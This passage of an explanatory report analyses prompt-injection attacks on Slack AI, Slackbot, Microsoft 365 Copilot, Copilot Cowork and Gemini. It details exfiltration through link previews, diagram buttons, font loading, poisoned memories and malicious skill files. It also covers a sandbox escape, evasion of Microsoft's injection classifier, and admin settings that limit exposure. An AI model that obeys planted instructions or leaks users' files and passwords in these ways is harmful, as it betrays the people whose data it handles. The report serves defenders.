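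Slack (2024) then announced that it had deployed a patch on 20 August, the day PromptArmor published its finding, and that it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. It said the attack was possible only "under very limited and specific circumstances" and for someone with an account in the same workspace. SC Media could not get Slack to confirm directly that the patch addressed PromptArmor's finding, but Slack's announcement refers to a researcher's blog post of the same date.

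"Very limited" is a fair description of two conditions, that the user must click and that the attacker must have an account. The other conditions are ordinary, since people keep secrets in private channels and ask an assistant to find them. Attackers also get into Slack workspaces, and PromptArmor mentions earlier leaks through Slack at Disney, Uber, EA and Twitter.

Slack told ITPro that the patch ensures attackers "cannot exploit this issue", but did not describe the change in either of its statements. The patch took a day, so Slack is more likely to have filtered links or altered the model's instructions than to have redesigned the search. PromptArmor has not reported whether the original attack still worked after the patch.

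### Public search and obedient models

Slack was right that its search worked as designed. Someone who found the attacker's post through an ordinary search would see a strange message, its author's name and a channel with one member, and would probably ignore it. The search rule allowed the post to reach the developer's assistant, but the theft happened because the model treated the post as an instruction.

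Slack could have limited Slack AI to channels that the user had joined, which would have excluded a channel whose only member was the attacker. The attacker could still have posted the payload in a channel that the developer had joined, but somebody would have been more likely to notice it. The limit would also have made Slack AI less useful to customers, since new employees often need answers from channels they have never heard of.

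If the model had ignored the instruction, the public search would have done little harm, though the developer might have received an odd answer that quoted both messages. AI developers don't have a reliable way to make a model ignore such instructions, so control over links matters. Without a working link, the answer would still have been wrong, but the key would have stayed in Slack.

### The same question in 2026

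Slack still lets people search public channels they haven't joined. *Using the Real-time Search API*, Slack's documentation for apps that search a workspace, states that the person searching must be a member of the workspace but not of the public channel. Slack's own AI answers also still use public channels, and Stanford University IT's *Reclaim Your Time* tells staff and students that these include channels they haven't joined.

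The search interface for apps does limit the results according to where the user asks. Slack introduced the limits so that an app would not reveal private material to other people in a conversation, but they also affect whether a planted post can meet a secret:

| Where the user asks the app | What the app can search | Could the key and the planted post meet? |
|---|---|---|
| A public channel | Public channels only | No, because the key is in a private channel |
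| A private channel or group message | That conversation and all public channels in the workspace | Yes, if the key is in that conversation |
| A channel shared with another company | That channel only | Only if it contains both |
| A service outside Slack | Everything the user can read and has allowed the app to search | Yes |

A developer who asks an app for the key from inside their own private channel therefore recreates the conditions of the 2024 attack. Whether the attack would work depends on what happens after the search.

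Slack now puts several protections, which it calls the Slack AI Guardrails, between the search and the user. Slack says these include safety instructions for the model, "context engineering" to reduce the risk of prompt injection, filtering of web addresses to prevent phishing, and checks on the format of answers. There are also content filters, which administrators can set to Maximum, Default or None. The Default setting is supposed to block prompt attacks.

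The content filters may do little in this case. Slack's *Securing the Agentic Enterprise* (2025) states that they analyse users' queries, and Slack's AI principles add that this happens before a query reaches the assistant. The developer's query is harmless, and the payload would be in the messages that the search retrieves. Slack does not say whether the filters also examine those messages.

Filtering web addresses is more promising, because it could stop data from leaving even when the model follows the attacker's instructions. A list of known dangerous sites would miss a newly registered one, while a list of trusted sites would block it, although attackers got past such lists in ChatGPT and in Salesforce's own Agentforce. Slack has not published which approach it uses, and nobody appears to have published an independent test of the guardrails.

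Slack's commitment to citations is no stronger than before. In 2024 its security page stated that results "include citations" to the message behind an answer. The page now says that responses "may include" them, while Slack's guide to its AI features still describes them as part of every search answer. None of these pages commits Slack to citing every message that influenced an answer, which is what the developer would have needed.

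Slack also promises that its AI features will never use private channels that the user doesn't belong to. This protects against a colleague who asks the assistant for somebody else's secrets. It would not have prevented the 2024 attack, because the developer was allowed to see everything in the answer.

### What Slackbot adds

Slack's main assistant is now Slackbot, which the company describes as a personal agent for work. Slack's guide says that it can read all public information in the workspace and anything private that the user can read. It can also view the user's calendar, search the web, use connected services and work in Salesforce. An attacker without a Slack account might therefore be able to get a payload to Slackbot through a web page or a calendar invitation. Researchers do not appear to have published a successful attack on Slackbot, so this possibility is inferred from its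 design.

A user must click Confirm before Slackbot edits a shared canvas. This helps against attacks like Miggo's, in which the assistant writes private data where others can read it. The guide does not describe the same step for every action Slackbot can take.

Users can also forward a prompt to a colleague or a channel, and anyone who can see it can run it in their own Slackbot with one click. Running it turns a colleague's text into a real instruction from the user, who may not have read it closely. A filter couldn't treat the prompt as suspicious just because someone else wrote it. The user does at least choose to run it, unlike the developer in PromptArmor's example, who never chose to run the planted post.

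### Link previews that remove the click

When someone posts a link, Slack automatically fetches the page to show a title and a picture, which programmers call unfurling. Slack's documentation, as quoted in Embrace The Red's *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, says that it unfurls links in messages from users and apps by default. Johann Rehberger, who runs Embrace The Red, recognised that this could leak data. If an injected assistant posts a link that contains a secret, Slack requests the address and sends the secret to the attacker's server before anyone clicks. Willison (2024), in a note with the same title, wrote that he hadn't thought of this way of leaking data before. He posted the note on 21 August, the day Slack announced its patch.

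Slack AI's answers evidently did not load link previews automatically in PromptArmor's tests, since the developer had to click. Other companies' assistants post ordinary Slack messages, where links can be previewed, and in 2025 Rehberger found that these previews could leak data through a Slack connector that Anthropic had published as an example for developers. Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* describes a user who asks Claude to summarise a document and post the summary for their team. Instructions in the document make Claude read the latest message in one Slack channel and post a link containing it in another, private channel. Slack's preview software then requests the link, which sends the message to the linked server without a click. In a second demonstration, invisible characters in a source code file led Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to leak an API key from the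 developer's computer.

The preview sent the data outside the company, so limiting the assistant to one private channel would not have prevented the leak. A cautious company might have set that limit and thought it safe to stop approving each message, because only colleagues could read the channel.

Rehberger reported the flaw to Anthropic on 27 May 2025. Anthropic archived the connector two days later and has no plan to patch it. Rehberger does not know whether the report and the archiving were related. The fix is two settings that turn off link and media previews. The connector still had more than 14,000 downloads a week when Rehberger published the advisory. He estimates that tens of thousands of installations could be vulnerable, but automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so the number may be much lower. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-34072* (2025), an entry in the Spanish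 cybersecurity institute's database, lists the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10. Rehberger scored it 7.5.

PromptArmor returned to the subject in 2026 with *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps*. It found that OpenClaw, an assistant that people run on their own devices and often control through a chat app, leaked data through previews in Telegram with the default settings. Slack has the same kind of preview, but PromptArmor documents only the Telegram setup in detail. PromptArmor wants chat companies to let developers turn off previews for particular channels, so that assistants can post there safely.

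OpenClaw also had a flaw specific to Slack. According to CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-24764*, versions up to 2026.2.2 could copy a channel's topic and description into the assistant's standing instructions. Text from another workspace member could then appear to the model as if the developer had written it. The entry rates the flaw's severity at only 3.7, partly because it is difficult to exploit, and the next version fixed it.

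Slack's guidance for developers still does not mention the preview problem. Kemple's *Data & security best practices for agentic Slack apps*, updated in April 2026, recommends giving apps as few permissions as possible and having administrators approve them, which would limit what a hijacked assistant could read. But it lists permission to post messages among the low-risk permissions that a company can always allow. Rehberger's attack used that permission to send private messages out of Slack.

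## Documents and Teams messages in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot can read a user's mail, Teams chats and SharePoint files, so an attacker has many places to put a payload. Getting the data out has been harder, because Microsoft has closed one route after another. Johann Rehberger's 2024 attack, described in Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot*, used an email or shared document to make Copilot fetch other emails and hide data in a link as characters the user couldn't see. EchoLeak used an image to get data out and, according to Fortune (2025), required only an email to the victim. Researchers have since got data out through a diagram, a font and a Teams message.

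### A diagram that looked like a login button

In August 2025 the security researcher Adam Logue reported an attack on Copilot that started with an Excel file. Cyber Security News' *Copilot Prompt Injection Vulnerability*, which follows the account on Logue's own blog, describes these steps:

1. The attacker hides instructions in white text on several sheets of a workbook.
2. The user asks Copilot to summarise the workbook.
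3. The hidden text changes the task in stages, until Copilot is searching the user's recent emails instead of summarising.
4. Copilot encodes the emails and splits the result into short lines.
5. Copilot draws a diagram that looks like a login button with a padlock. The button's link contains the encoded emails.
6. The user clicks the button, expecting to sign in and see the document's protected content, and the attacker's server records the link's address.

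Copilot could draw the button because it supported Mermaid, a tool that turns text into flowcharts. Mermaid lets the writer style a box and attach a link to it, so the box can look like a button.

The encoding was hexadecimal, which writes each ordinary letter as two digits, so "Cat" becomes 436174. This doubles the length of the text but removes the spaces and punctuation that can break a web address. Splitting the result into short lines kept it within Mermaid's limits. The encoding probably also helped hide the theft, because a Copilot user who checked the link would have seen only a long string of digits and letters, whereas the developer in the Slack AI attack could have seen their own key at the end of the link.

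As in the Slack AI attack, the user had to click, and Cyber Security News does not report any test of how many users would click. An earlier Mermaid attack on the code editor Cursor needed no click because the diagrams could load remote images.

Microsoft had trouble reproducing the attack at first, so Logue sent videos. Microsoft confirmed the flaw on 8 September and fixed it by 26 September, six weeks after his full report. The fix removed working links from the diagrams, so Copilot could still draw a login button, but clicking it did nothing. This blocked the route for sending data out but did not make Copilot any less likely to follow instructions written in white text in a spreadsheet.

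According to daily.dev's summary of his post, Logue received no bounty because Microsoft 365 Copilot was outside the scope of Microsoft's rewards at the time. This gave researchers little incentive to look for flaws in a product that reads corporate mail. Rehberger received a bounty for a Copilot attack in December 2025, and Microsoft now has a bounty programme for Microsoft 365 Copilot. The programme normally excludes prompt injections that affect only the attacker, but that rule would not exclude Logue's attack.

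### A font that carried an email out

On 16 October 2025, less than three weeks after Microsoft had fixed the diagram flaw, Rehberger reported another way to get data out of Copilot. Copilot had recently begun to display HTML pages inside the chat, and Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* explains how he used this feature to steal email. The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-24299 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

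Copilot removed images from the pages it displayed, so the trick behind GeminiJack did not work. Rehberger then asked Copilot to write a page that used as many methods as possible to load something from another server. One method worked because Copilot did not remove background images set in the page's style sheet.

A second defence, the content security policy, still applied to that image. This policy lists the servers from which a browser may load each type of item on a page. Copilot's policy varied by application, since Word Online, Excel Online and the main chat are separate websites. Some of the lists included domains where Microsoft's customers can host their own content, the same weakness that let the AgentFlayer researchers use Azure against ChatGPT. Rehberger found a simpler method, because the policies were looser for fonts than for images. In many of the applications, a page that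 requested a custom font could contact his own server.

Copilot showed the page's code by default and loaded nothing until the user switched to the preview. So Rehberger added to his payload a request to open the preview, and Copilot opened it.

In Rehberger's main demonstration, someone shares a Word document with the user, who opens it and types a greeting to Copilot. Copilot reads the document, searches the user's mailbox for an email with a particular subject, and displays a page that loads a font from a web address containing the email's contents. When the browser requests the font, it sends those contents to the attacker. Rehberger calls this zero-click, although the user has to open the malicious document, which GeminiJack's victims did not have to do.

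The videos, Microsoft's confirmation and the bounty leave little doubt that the attack worked in Word and Excel. Rehberger says Copilot opened the preview "reliably" but does not report the number of attempts.

MITRE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) appeared on 19 March, two weeks after the fix. A copy of the record at GCVE (2026) classifies the flaw as command injection, a failure to neutralise special elements in a command. That category suits older flaws, in which a program passes a user's text to a command line and the developer can fix the problem by neutralising characters such as semicolons, but Rehberger's payload was ordinary English and contained no such characters. The record also lists Copilot as an exclusively hosted service, so Microsoft made the repair on its own servers and customers had nothing to install. The US cybersecurity agency CISA had recorded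 no exploitation as of 21 March.

The repair took 140 days from the first report, more than three times as long as the repair of the diagrams. Rehberger thinks Microsoft should also adopt a method that Google and OpenAI use, in which the assistant loads an address automatically only if the company's search engine has already found it on the public web. An address that ends in a freshly stolen email is new, so the search engine can't have found it. He acknowledges that small amounts of data can still leak with this method.

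### A false memory that waited for passwords

Rehberger could also make the theft continue after the conversation ended. During 2025 Microsoft gave Copilot a long-term memory, on by default, that saves facts about the user for later conversations. Rehberger put his payload in the middle of a biography of Albert Einstein. When the user uploaded the file and asked for a summary, Copilot gave a normal one, then asked whether it had been helpful. If the user answered "yes" or "no", Copilot saved a false preference to its memory, that the user wanted passwords and codes displayed on a page with a custom font.

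This is the delayed triggering that Rehberger had earlier used on Gemini. From then on, whenever the user pasted a password into a conversation, Copilot displayed such a page and the browser sent the password to Rehberger's server. Unlike the attacks described so far, this one could steal a password created after the assistant read the payload.

Copilot showed a small "Memory updated" note under the user's message. A company's administrators would have had less evidence, because according to Microsoft's documentation in April 2026, changes to Copilot's memory leave no entries in the audit log. An investigator could find the false memory in the user's account but might not be able to tell when it was added or which document it came from. According to Embrace The Red, Microsoft reported the memory attack fixed on 6 December 2025. The direct theft through fonts apparently remained possible for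 almost three more months.

### The message that Copilot Cowork sent to its own user

Copilot Cowork is an agent in Microsoft 365 that does longer jobs, such as organising an inbox or writing a weekly report. It runs in Microsoft's cloud on Anthropic's Claude models, with the user's permissions. In May 2026, while Cowork was still in preview, PromptArmor described an attack on it in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*. Microsoft made Cowork generally available on 16 June, according to Collab365's *Copilot Cowork reaches GA with SharePoint permission stakes*.

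Some summaries say that the payload arrived in a shared document. PromptArmor's own report is clear that it was in a skill file that the victim uploaded. A skill is a set of written instructions for a particular job, and people often use skills they have found online. The attack ran as follows:

1. The victim uploads a skill of 81 lines, five of which are malicious.
2. The victim asks Cowork to review what they worked on that week, and Cowork loads the skill.
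3. The malicious lines claim that an online service can create previews of the documents for the summary.
4. Cowork obtains a download link for each file and adds it to the address of an image on the attacker's website.
5. Cowork sends the victim a Teams message containing the images, without asking for approval.
6. The victim opens the message, Teams requests the images, and the attacker receives the download links.

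The attack therefore used Teams to get data out, not to inject the prompt. The only malicious message the victim received came from their own assistant.

According to Microsoft's user guide, Cowork asks for permission before sensitive actions, "like sending an email or posting a message in Teams". PromptArmor found that Cowork sends messages addressed to the user without asking, and that no setting lets the user change this.

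Microsoft's documentation does not mention the exception for messages users send themselves. Presumably it exists because such a message can't embarrass the user or give a colleague something they shouldn't have. The guide also suggests asking Cowork to send a briefing every morning at nine, and having to approve each one before reading it would be a nuisance. But it was a mistake to judge the message only by its recipient, because its remote images could still carry data to an attacker. A similar problem occurred when Gemini added an event to the user's own calendar, where colleagues could read it.

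The victim couldn't easily have caught this by watching Cowork. It lists its actions as it works, but PromptArmor found that the list did not show the content of the malicious message, even when the user clicked on the Teams entry. Microsoft's *Application card*, a description of Cowork's design and safety measures, calls approval the primary safety mechanism. It says that approval ensures "no irreversible action is taken without explicit human consent", which should cover sending a stranger the means to download a company's accounts.

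PromptArmor published the attack to warn users about a risk in the product's design, and did not present it as a bug for Microsoft to fix first. Willison (2026) agrees that the problem is general and calls preventing such leaks the biggest challenge in designing agents.

### Why a link was worth more than text

Normally, SharePoint requires people to sign in and checks whether they have permission to read a file before opening it. A pre-authenticated download link skips this check because the proof of permission is part of the address, so anyone who has the link can download the file. Such links are useful for programs that pass files between services, and Cowork could create them for any file its user could open.

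Download links also remove the limit on how much data an image can carry out. GeminiJack had to fit the stolen text into the image's address, which restricted it to roughly a few emails at a time. A download link is the same length whether it points to a one-page memo or a workbook with ten thousand customers in it. Cowork also doesn't have to copy out the file's contents correctly, because they never have to pass through the model.

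Links of this kind usually expire, and the attacker receives them only when the victim opens the message. If the victim left the message unread overnight, the links might have expired before the attacker received them. PromptArmor does not discuss this possible obstacle or say how long the links lasted in its tests.

PromptArmor recommends that administrators block downloads from particular SharePoint sites. Cowork can then still read the files but can't get download links for them. The block has a serious drawback, since employees can no longer print or sync those files or open them in desktop Word or Excel. It also doesn't affect the images. An injected agent could presumably still copy text from a file into an image's address, as Gemini did, though it would send out much less data that way.

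### Five trials out of five

PromptArmor reports that the attack completed every step in all five trials, and that it worked however the user phrased the request, as long as Cowork loaded the skill. The first tests used Cowork's automatic setting, which chooses between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. PromptArmor then selected Opus 4.7 directly and succeeded with the same payload.

Opus 4.7, the stronger model, leaked more than the automatic setting because it searched more thoroughly for recent work. It leaked the files that the automatic setting had found, as well as every document from the user's other Cowork sessions that week. An assistant that is better at finding files for its user also finds more for an attacker if it doesn't distinguish the attacker's instructions from the user's.

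Five successes in five trials rule out a rare fluke but don't establish that the attack nearly always works. An attack that worked only 55% of the time would still succeed in all five trials about 5% of the time. PromptArmor also doesn't say how it divided the trials between the two model settings.

The skill file matters more than the small number. Cowork is supposed to follow the instructions in a skill but treat an email or a budget as information. The five malicious lines came with 76 legitimate ones that the user wanted Cowork to obey. PromptArmor says the attack does not depend on the payload's source and mentions web pages and connected services as alternatives, but its report documents trials only with the skill. The same lines in a shared Word document might well succeed less often.

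A colleague might be able to plant a skill without persuading the victim to upload anything. Cowork automatically loads custom skills from a folder in the user's OneDrive at the start of every conversation. PromptArmor's *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* (2026) warns that anyone who can write to that OneDrive can add one. Few people knowingly let others edit that folder, but someone who has shared their whole Documents folder with an assistant or a project team may have done so without realising. PromptArmor does not demonstrate this variant. Microsoft says it does not validate custom skills, so users have to judge them for themselves.

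### When the review runs every Friday

Cowork users can schedule up to five prompts. PromptArmor points out that a weekly review is the kind of job people would automate, which makes the attack worse. It bases this on how scheduled prompts work and does not report testing one.

A scheduled task loads the skill automatically, so the user no longer has to ask for anything. The theft would also repeat every Friday, when the review collects links to that week's documents, so one bad skill could expose a year of work.

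When a user activates a schedule, Cowork offers to run the task immediately so that they can follow it and approve its actions, but later runs happen unattended. The user's absence gives some protection against most harmful actions, since a task that needs approval would presumably wait until the user came back. But a message to the user needs no approval, so an unattended run can still send one in Teams.

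Somebody still has to open that message for the images to load, but this offers little protection because the message is a report the user asked for and is expecting.

### A skill that ran its own program

PromptArmor later found a more direct route out of Cowork, which also began with a skill from the internet. A skill can include scripts as well as text, and Cowork runs the scripts in a sandbox, an isolated environment that is supposed to have no access to outside servers. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* describes a skill for checking documents for inconsistencies. Its script produced a genuine report while running commands from the attacker.

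The script reached outside the sandbox through a service that copies files between the sandbox and Cowork's storage. The service ran outside the sandbox and would fetch a file from any web address it received. The script gave it an address on the attacker's server, which returned a file of commands. The script ran the commands and sent back the results by asking the service to fetch another address with the results in it. By repeating this every couple of seconds, the attacker could search the victim's Outlook, SharePoint and Teams data almost interactively. Clicking Cowork's stop button ended the agent's turn but left the script running in the background.

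This attack depended much less on fooling the model, because Cowork only had to run a script that came with a skill the user had chosen. The victim did not have to open a message afterwards. The attack is closer to ordinary malware than to prompt injection, although PromptArmor notes that an injection could have used the same gap. PromptArmor reported the flaw on 24 June 2026, and Microsoft confirmed on 19 August that it had mitigated the flaw.

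### Teams as a way in

A stranger or guest who can message someone in Teams might also be able to get instructions to that person's Copilot. PromptArmor's guide lists Teams messages among the injection surfaces for Cowork, including chats with outsiders and guests, channel history and direct messages. Rehberger also counts chats as untrusted content that Microsoft 365 Copilot takes in.

PromptArmor's guide does not demonstrate a payload that arrives through Teams. Its example for that entry is the 2024 Slack AI attack, which worked in another company's chat product. The same steps could plausibly work in Teams, but Teams has its own rules on who can contact whom, and Copilot has its own search and filters, so the Slack result is weak evidence of how often a Teams message would succeed.

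The evidence for Teams as an exit route is better and predates Cowork. EchoLeak's image had to come from a server on Copilot's list of permitted addresses, which included Teams domains. Willison (2025) explains that one of those domains hosted an open redirect, an address that forwards a request to any address it contains. The browser contacted Microsoft's own server, as the policy required, and the request was forwarded to the attacker with the stolen data, whether or not the victim ever opened Teams.

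### How attackers got past Microsoft's classifier

Microsoft calls indirect prompt injection a cross-prompt injection attack, or XPIA, and Copilot has an XPIA classifier that is supposed to detect it. Unlike a fix to diagrams or fonts, a classifier could in principle stop an attack whatever exit route it uses.

EchoLeak is the best-documented case of an attack that evaded the classifier. Reddy and Gujral list this evasion as one of the attack's steps. The flaw's discoverers, quoted by Willison, explain that the payload addressed the "email recipient" and told that recipient never to refer to the email, supposedly for compliance reasons. Like Miggo's invitation, it read as an ordinary office request, which gives a classifier little to detect.

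Logue instead drew on TaskTracker, Microsoft's research into detecting when outside text pulls a model away from the user's task, and wrote instructions that changed the task step by step. Cyber Security News says he tested the payload extensively before it worked.

Rehberger's later experience suggests that Microsoft's filtering has improved, at least against known attacks. Shortly before his talk, he retried an attack on the consumer version of Copilot, which consistently blocked the document he had used before. Microsoft told him that it had been able to reproduce the attack a few months earlier but no longer could. He suspects that Microsoft added guardrails and input filters. He had less trouble with the protections around Copilot's hidden instructions and tools. Microsoft had blocked his old method of asking for the hidden instructions in German. Copilot also refused to list its tools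 when he asked directly, but it gave him their names when he asked for an XML document containing them.

For Cowork, Microsoft's card describes classifiers for hate speech, violence, sexual content, self-harm and protected material in users' prompts and Cowork's responses. A polite claim about a preview service fits none of these categories, and it appears in a skill file, not in the user's prompt. The card lists this kind of attack, which it calls "indirect jailbreak", among the risks Microsoft tested, but the section on those tests gives no rates, so a customer can't tell how many attacks the filters miss.

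Rehberger argues that a company can realistically enforce a rule only on the route by which data leaves. The Copilot cases mostly support him, since Microsoft could remove links from diagrams completely but could only make its classifier harder to fool. They also show that his approach takes a lot of work, because Microsoft dealt with images in Bing Chat in 2023 and then had to deal with them, or something that behaved like them, again in diagrams, style sheets, fonts and Teams messages.

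## Which sharing settings let the text in

Customers had to wait for Microsoft to remove the links from Copilot's diagrams, but they do control some settings, which act at different stages of an attack. Delivery settings control whose text can arrive in a calendar, file store or chat. Reading settings control where the assistant searches when the user hasn't specified an item. Action settings control what the assistant may do or display without approval. An attack has to get past all of these, so a single strict setting can stop it.

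### Three options for calendar invitations

Google's *Manage invitations in Calendar* lists three options:

- With "From everyone", Calendar adds every invitation that goes directly to the user's email address.
- With "Only if the sender is known", Calendar adds invitations from colleagues, contacts and people the user has previously interacted with. Other invitations arrive by email.
- With "When I respond to the invitation in email", Calendar adds an event only after the user replies.

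Even with the "From everyone" setting, an invitation sent to a Google Group doesn't appear on a member's calendar until that member responds by email. An attacker therefore can't put a payload on every employee's calendar by sending one invitation to a company mailing list.

Google does not state the default option for new accounts on that page, and other sources disagree about it. Techlicious' *Google Calendar is adding scam billing notices to your schedule* and Infobae's *Cómo evitar que un desconocido te llene el calendario del celular* (2026) report that Calendar adds strangers' invitations unless the user changes the setting. thenote.app's *New admin controls for adding invitations to Google Calendar*, a summary of a Google notice from August 2026, also gives "From everyone" as the default. But Calendly's *How to allow Google Calendar invitations from unknown senders* reports that, by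 default, a stranger's invitation stays off the calendar until the recipient acts. Calendly runs a scheduling service, so it has good reason to know what happens to first invitations.

"From everyone" is probably still the usual default. Grossi (2026) reports in *Google Calendaring with Outside Collaborators* that Brown University was replacing this setting in March 2026. The evidence is weaker than the number of sources suggests. Infobae draws partly on Techlicious, and the August notice may describe the initial setting of the new administrator control rather than the default for accounts. Calendly may be describing organisations that have already switched.

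The default setting matters to the dispute over the 2025 Gemini study because Google's Andy Wen contended that the researchers had changed it. Later sources mostly support the researchers, but none describes the default on a new account in early 2025.

Administrators can set the default for the whole organisation, a department or a group, as Google's *Automatically add events to calendars* explains. Until recently, any employee could override it. Suitebriar's *Google Workspace Updates Weekly Recap August 10th* reproduces Google's announcement of a control that lets administrators limit the options employees can choose. The control began to roll out on 14 August 2026, and a company can now remove "From everyone" from the menu. Personal accounts have no administrator, so private users like those in the Gemini study must change the setting themselves.

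Changing the setting affects only future invitations, so a payload already on the calendar stays there. In August 2026, Google also introduced a way to block a sender, which removes the current event and stops new invitations from that person (Google, 2026). Blocking helps only after someone has noticed the attack, and the attacker can open another account.

### Who still gets through

The known-sender option does not block invitations from a colleague, because a sender in the same organisation always counts as known. Google's *Prevent spam by adding invitations from known senders only to your calendar* (2022) introduced the option to reduce spam. The rule makes sense for that purpose but is less suited to preventing prompt injection, since a colleague may want to read another employee's private meetings.

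Outsiders can also become known senders. An attacker who takes over a contact's account gets through, as Exame's *Convites desconhecidos no Google Agenda* (2026) points out, and a user who clicks "I know the sender" by mistake lets that address through in future. Earlier interaction also counts, but Google's help page does not define it. Mount Holyoke College's guide, *Manage Google Calendar to block spam*, gives emails sent "to or from" a person as an example. If receiving one email were enough, a stranger could qualify just by writing first. Google presumably requires more, since the option would otherwise stop very little spam, but an attacker may have little trouble getting a reply to a harmless question.

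Only the reply-first option keeps invitations from both colleagues and strangers off the calendar until the user replies, and The New School's *Manage Invitations in Google Calendar* recommends it. But most employees answer a colleague's invitation after looking at the title and time, which adds the event and its description to the calendar. Mount Holyoke's guide lists "no" and "maybe" among the replies that add a stranger's event, so declining a suspicious invitation might also add it to the calendar. In the case of Perplexity's Comet browser, the user's request to accept the meeting triggered the attack.

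A filtered invitation still arrives as an email, and Gemini searches Gmail as well as Calendar by default. Nassi and colleagues had already attacked Gemini through email subjects. Filtering makes the attack harder because the invitation has to get past the spam filter, whereas Infobae reports that an event can appear on the calendar even when its email went to spam. Gemini is also less certain to retrieve an email than an event on the date the user asks about.

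Google lets users choose whether people with access to their calendar can see unanswered invitations, which is useful when someone else manages the calendar. Google does not say whether Gemini can also see these invitations, and its page on invitations does not mention Gemini.

Two other routes bypass the invitation options. On Android, other apps with permission to change the calendar can create events, and Google recommends checking that permission if spam continues. A separate Calendar feature adds flights, hotel reservations and other bookings from Gmail, and Techlicious notes that it keeps working whichever invitation option the user chooses. None of the calendar attacks described here used either route.

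### What Gemini searches by default

A delivered payload can't harm an assistant's user until the assistant reads it. In April 2026 Google announced Workspace Intelligence, a system that finds material for Gemini in Gmail, Chat, Calendar and Drive. Google's *Introducing Workspace Intelligence, with admin controls* (2026) presents it as a way to spare users from supplying context with every request. All four sources are on by default, according to Google's *Control Workspace Intelligence for generative AI features*. If a user asks Gemini in Docs for a project update, Gemini may draw on notes and chat discussions that the user didn't mention.

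Since 26 August 2026, users have also been able to ask Gemini such questions in Google Chat, where it can search mail, files and calendars to answer. Google notes in the same series of updates that companies use Chat spaces to work with outside clients and suppliers. Messages from these outsiders could therefore also contain planted text, although Google does not describe such an attack.

Google limits Gemini to content the user has permission to view. This protects other people's private files, but it doesn't keep planted text out, because an attacker who shares a document with someone also gives them permission to read it.

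Google says that Gemini may leave out content it detects as malicious, or may refuse to answer, but does not say that it skips items from outside the organisation. According to a note about school accounts, Workspace Intelligence can read files and messages shared with an adult user even if the person who shared them can't use the feature. This suggests that the sharer's own access to the feature makes no difference, but the note is about schools and does not establish how Gemini treats content from strangers.

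In its guidance on malicious content, Google advises users to be careful with files from unknown senders. That is reasonable advice for someone deciding whether to open a file, but it would not have helped the employee in the GeminiJack attack, who didn't know the planted document existed.

Administrators can turn off each source for Workspace Intelligence, but the switch doesn't keep Gemini away from that source entirely:

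- Users can still ask about a particular file, email or message, and Gemini can read whatever document they have open.
- The switch does not cover the Gemini app, whose access to Workspace data Google lets administrators control separately. In April 2025 Google said it would turn that access on by default, according to a copy of its notice in Devicebase's *Pre-configure the Google Workspace apps admin setting for the Gemini app* (2025).
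- Turning off Gemini's features inside one application does not stop Gemini in another application from reading its data, as Google explains.

An administrator who wants to keep Gemini from searching strangers' invitations therefore has to change at least two settings, because turning off Gemini's features in Calendar, the most obvious step, is not enough.

Turning off a source can also limit what a payload can make the assistant search. If Gmail is off, a planted document should no longer be able to start a general search of the user's mail. But Gemini may still use a specific email that someone refers to. Google does not explain whether an instruction hidden in a document counts as such a reference, so it is unclear how well the switch protects the user once an injection has worked.

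### Approval before another company's agent acts

When a user connects Google's services to another company's assistant, that company has largely decided which actions need approval. Google is now taking over part of that decision. In November 2026, it made two managed routes into Workspace generally available to outside agents: a set of Model Context Protocol servers and a command-line tool. Google's *Simplifying agent access while keeping organizations in control* (2026) lists user confirmations, audit logs and administrator controls among their built-in features.

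Google's new terms require agents to use one of these routes, and Google plans to start enforcing this on 1 February 2027. Help Net Security's *Google mandates MCP or CLI access for Workspace AI agents* (2026) reports that the routes require confirmation for sensitive operations, such as sending email, changing who can open a Drive file and making bulk edits. Conventional applications can keep using the older interfaces.

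Google controls the check on its own side, so the maker of an assistant can't leave it out. The check does not stop users from approving too quickly. In EdisonWatch's demonstration, ChatGPT already needed the user's approval before it emailed the stolen information to the attacker.

The rule may not cover every attack either. Creating a single calendar event is not among Help Net Security's examples, so an outside agent might still be able to carry out an attack like Miggo's without asking. Comet would presumably avoid the new routes, because it doesn't need a connector.

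Google also plans to let administrators and users mark emails, files and folders that outside agents may not retrieve. This could keep a hijacked agent away from a company's salary files. It would do less to keep payloads out, since people can't mark a malicious item they don't know about.

### The defaults compared

The entries below on Google Calendar and on what Gemini reads come mainly from Google's help pages. The Slack entries come from PromptArmor's attack and Slack's own documentation. The entries on Microsoft's products and on delivery through Drive come from researchers' tests and warnings, which can show that a route existed but not what the default setting is for new customers. "Unconfirmed" means that this evidence doesn't settle the question. A company that uses Microsoft 365 has to check the Microsoft settings in its own tenant.

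| Injection surface | Who can write there | Must the recipient accept? | Does the assistant read it unasked? | Can an administrator change this? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Calendar, "From everyone" | Anyone with the user's email address | No | Yes, by default | Yes, both delivery and reading |
| Google Calendar, known senders | Colleagues, contacts and people the user has interacted with | Only if the sender is unknown | Yes, by default. A stranger's invitation waits in Gmail, which Gemini also searches | Yes, both delivery and reading |
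| Google Calendar, reply first | Anyone whose invitation the user answers | The user must reply | Yes, by default, once the event is on the calendar | Yes, both delivery and reading |
| Google Drive | An outsider, in Noma's GeminiJack test | No, and the outsider could share without a notification | Yes, by default. Google states no exception for outsiders' files | Reading, yes. Limits on outside domains exist, but their effect on incoming files is unconfirmed |
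| Outlook invitations | A stranger, in one user's complaint | No, in the same complaint | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| OneDrive and SharePoint | Anyone with permission to write to the folder | Not for skills in the user's OneDrive, according to PromptArmor | Copilot Cowork loads those skills automatically | Administrators can block downloads from SharePoint sites. Control over outside sharing is unconfirmed |
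| Slack public channels | Members of the workspace | No | Yes, including channels the user hasn't joined | Content filters, yes. Excluding public channels is unconfirmed |
| Slack guests and partner channels | Guests and partners, in channels they can use | Not for each message | An app can search a partner channel when a user asks it something there. Guests' messages are unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
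| Teams chats with outsiders | Outsiders and guests, according to PromptArmor | Unconfirmed | PromptArmor lists these chats as a source for Cowork but did not test them | Unconfirmed |

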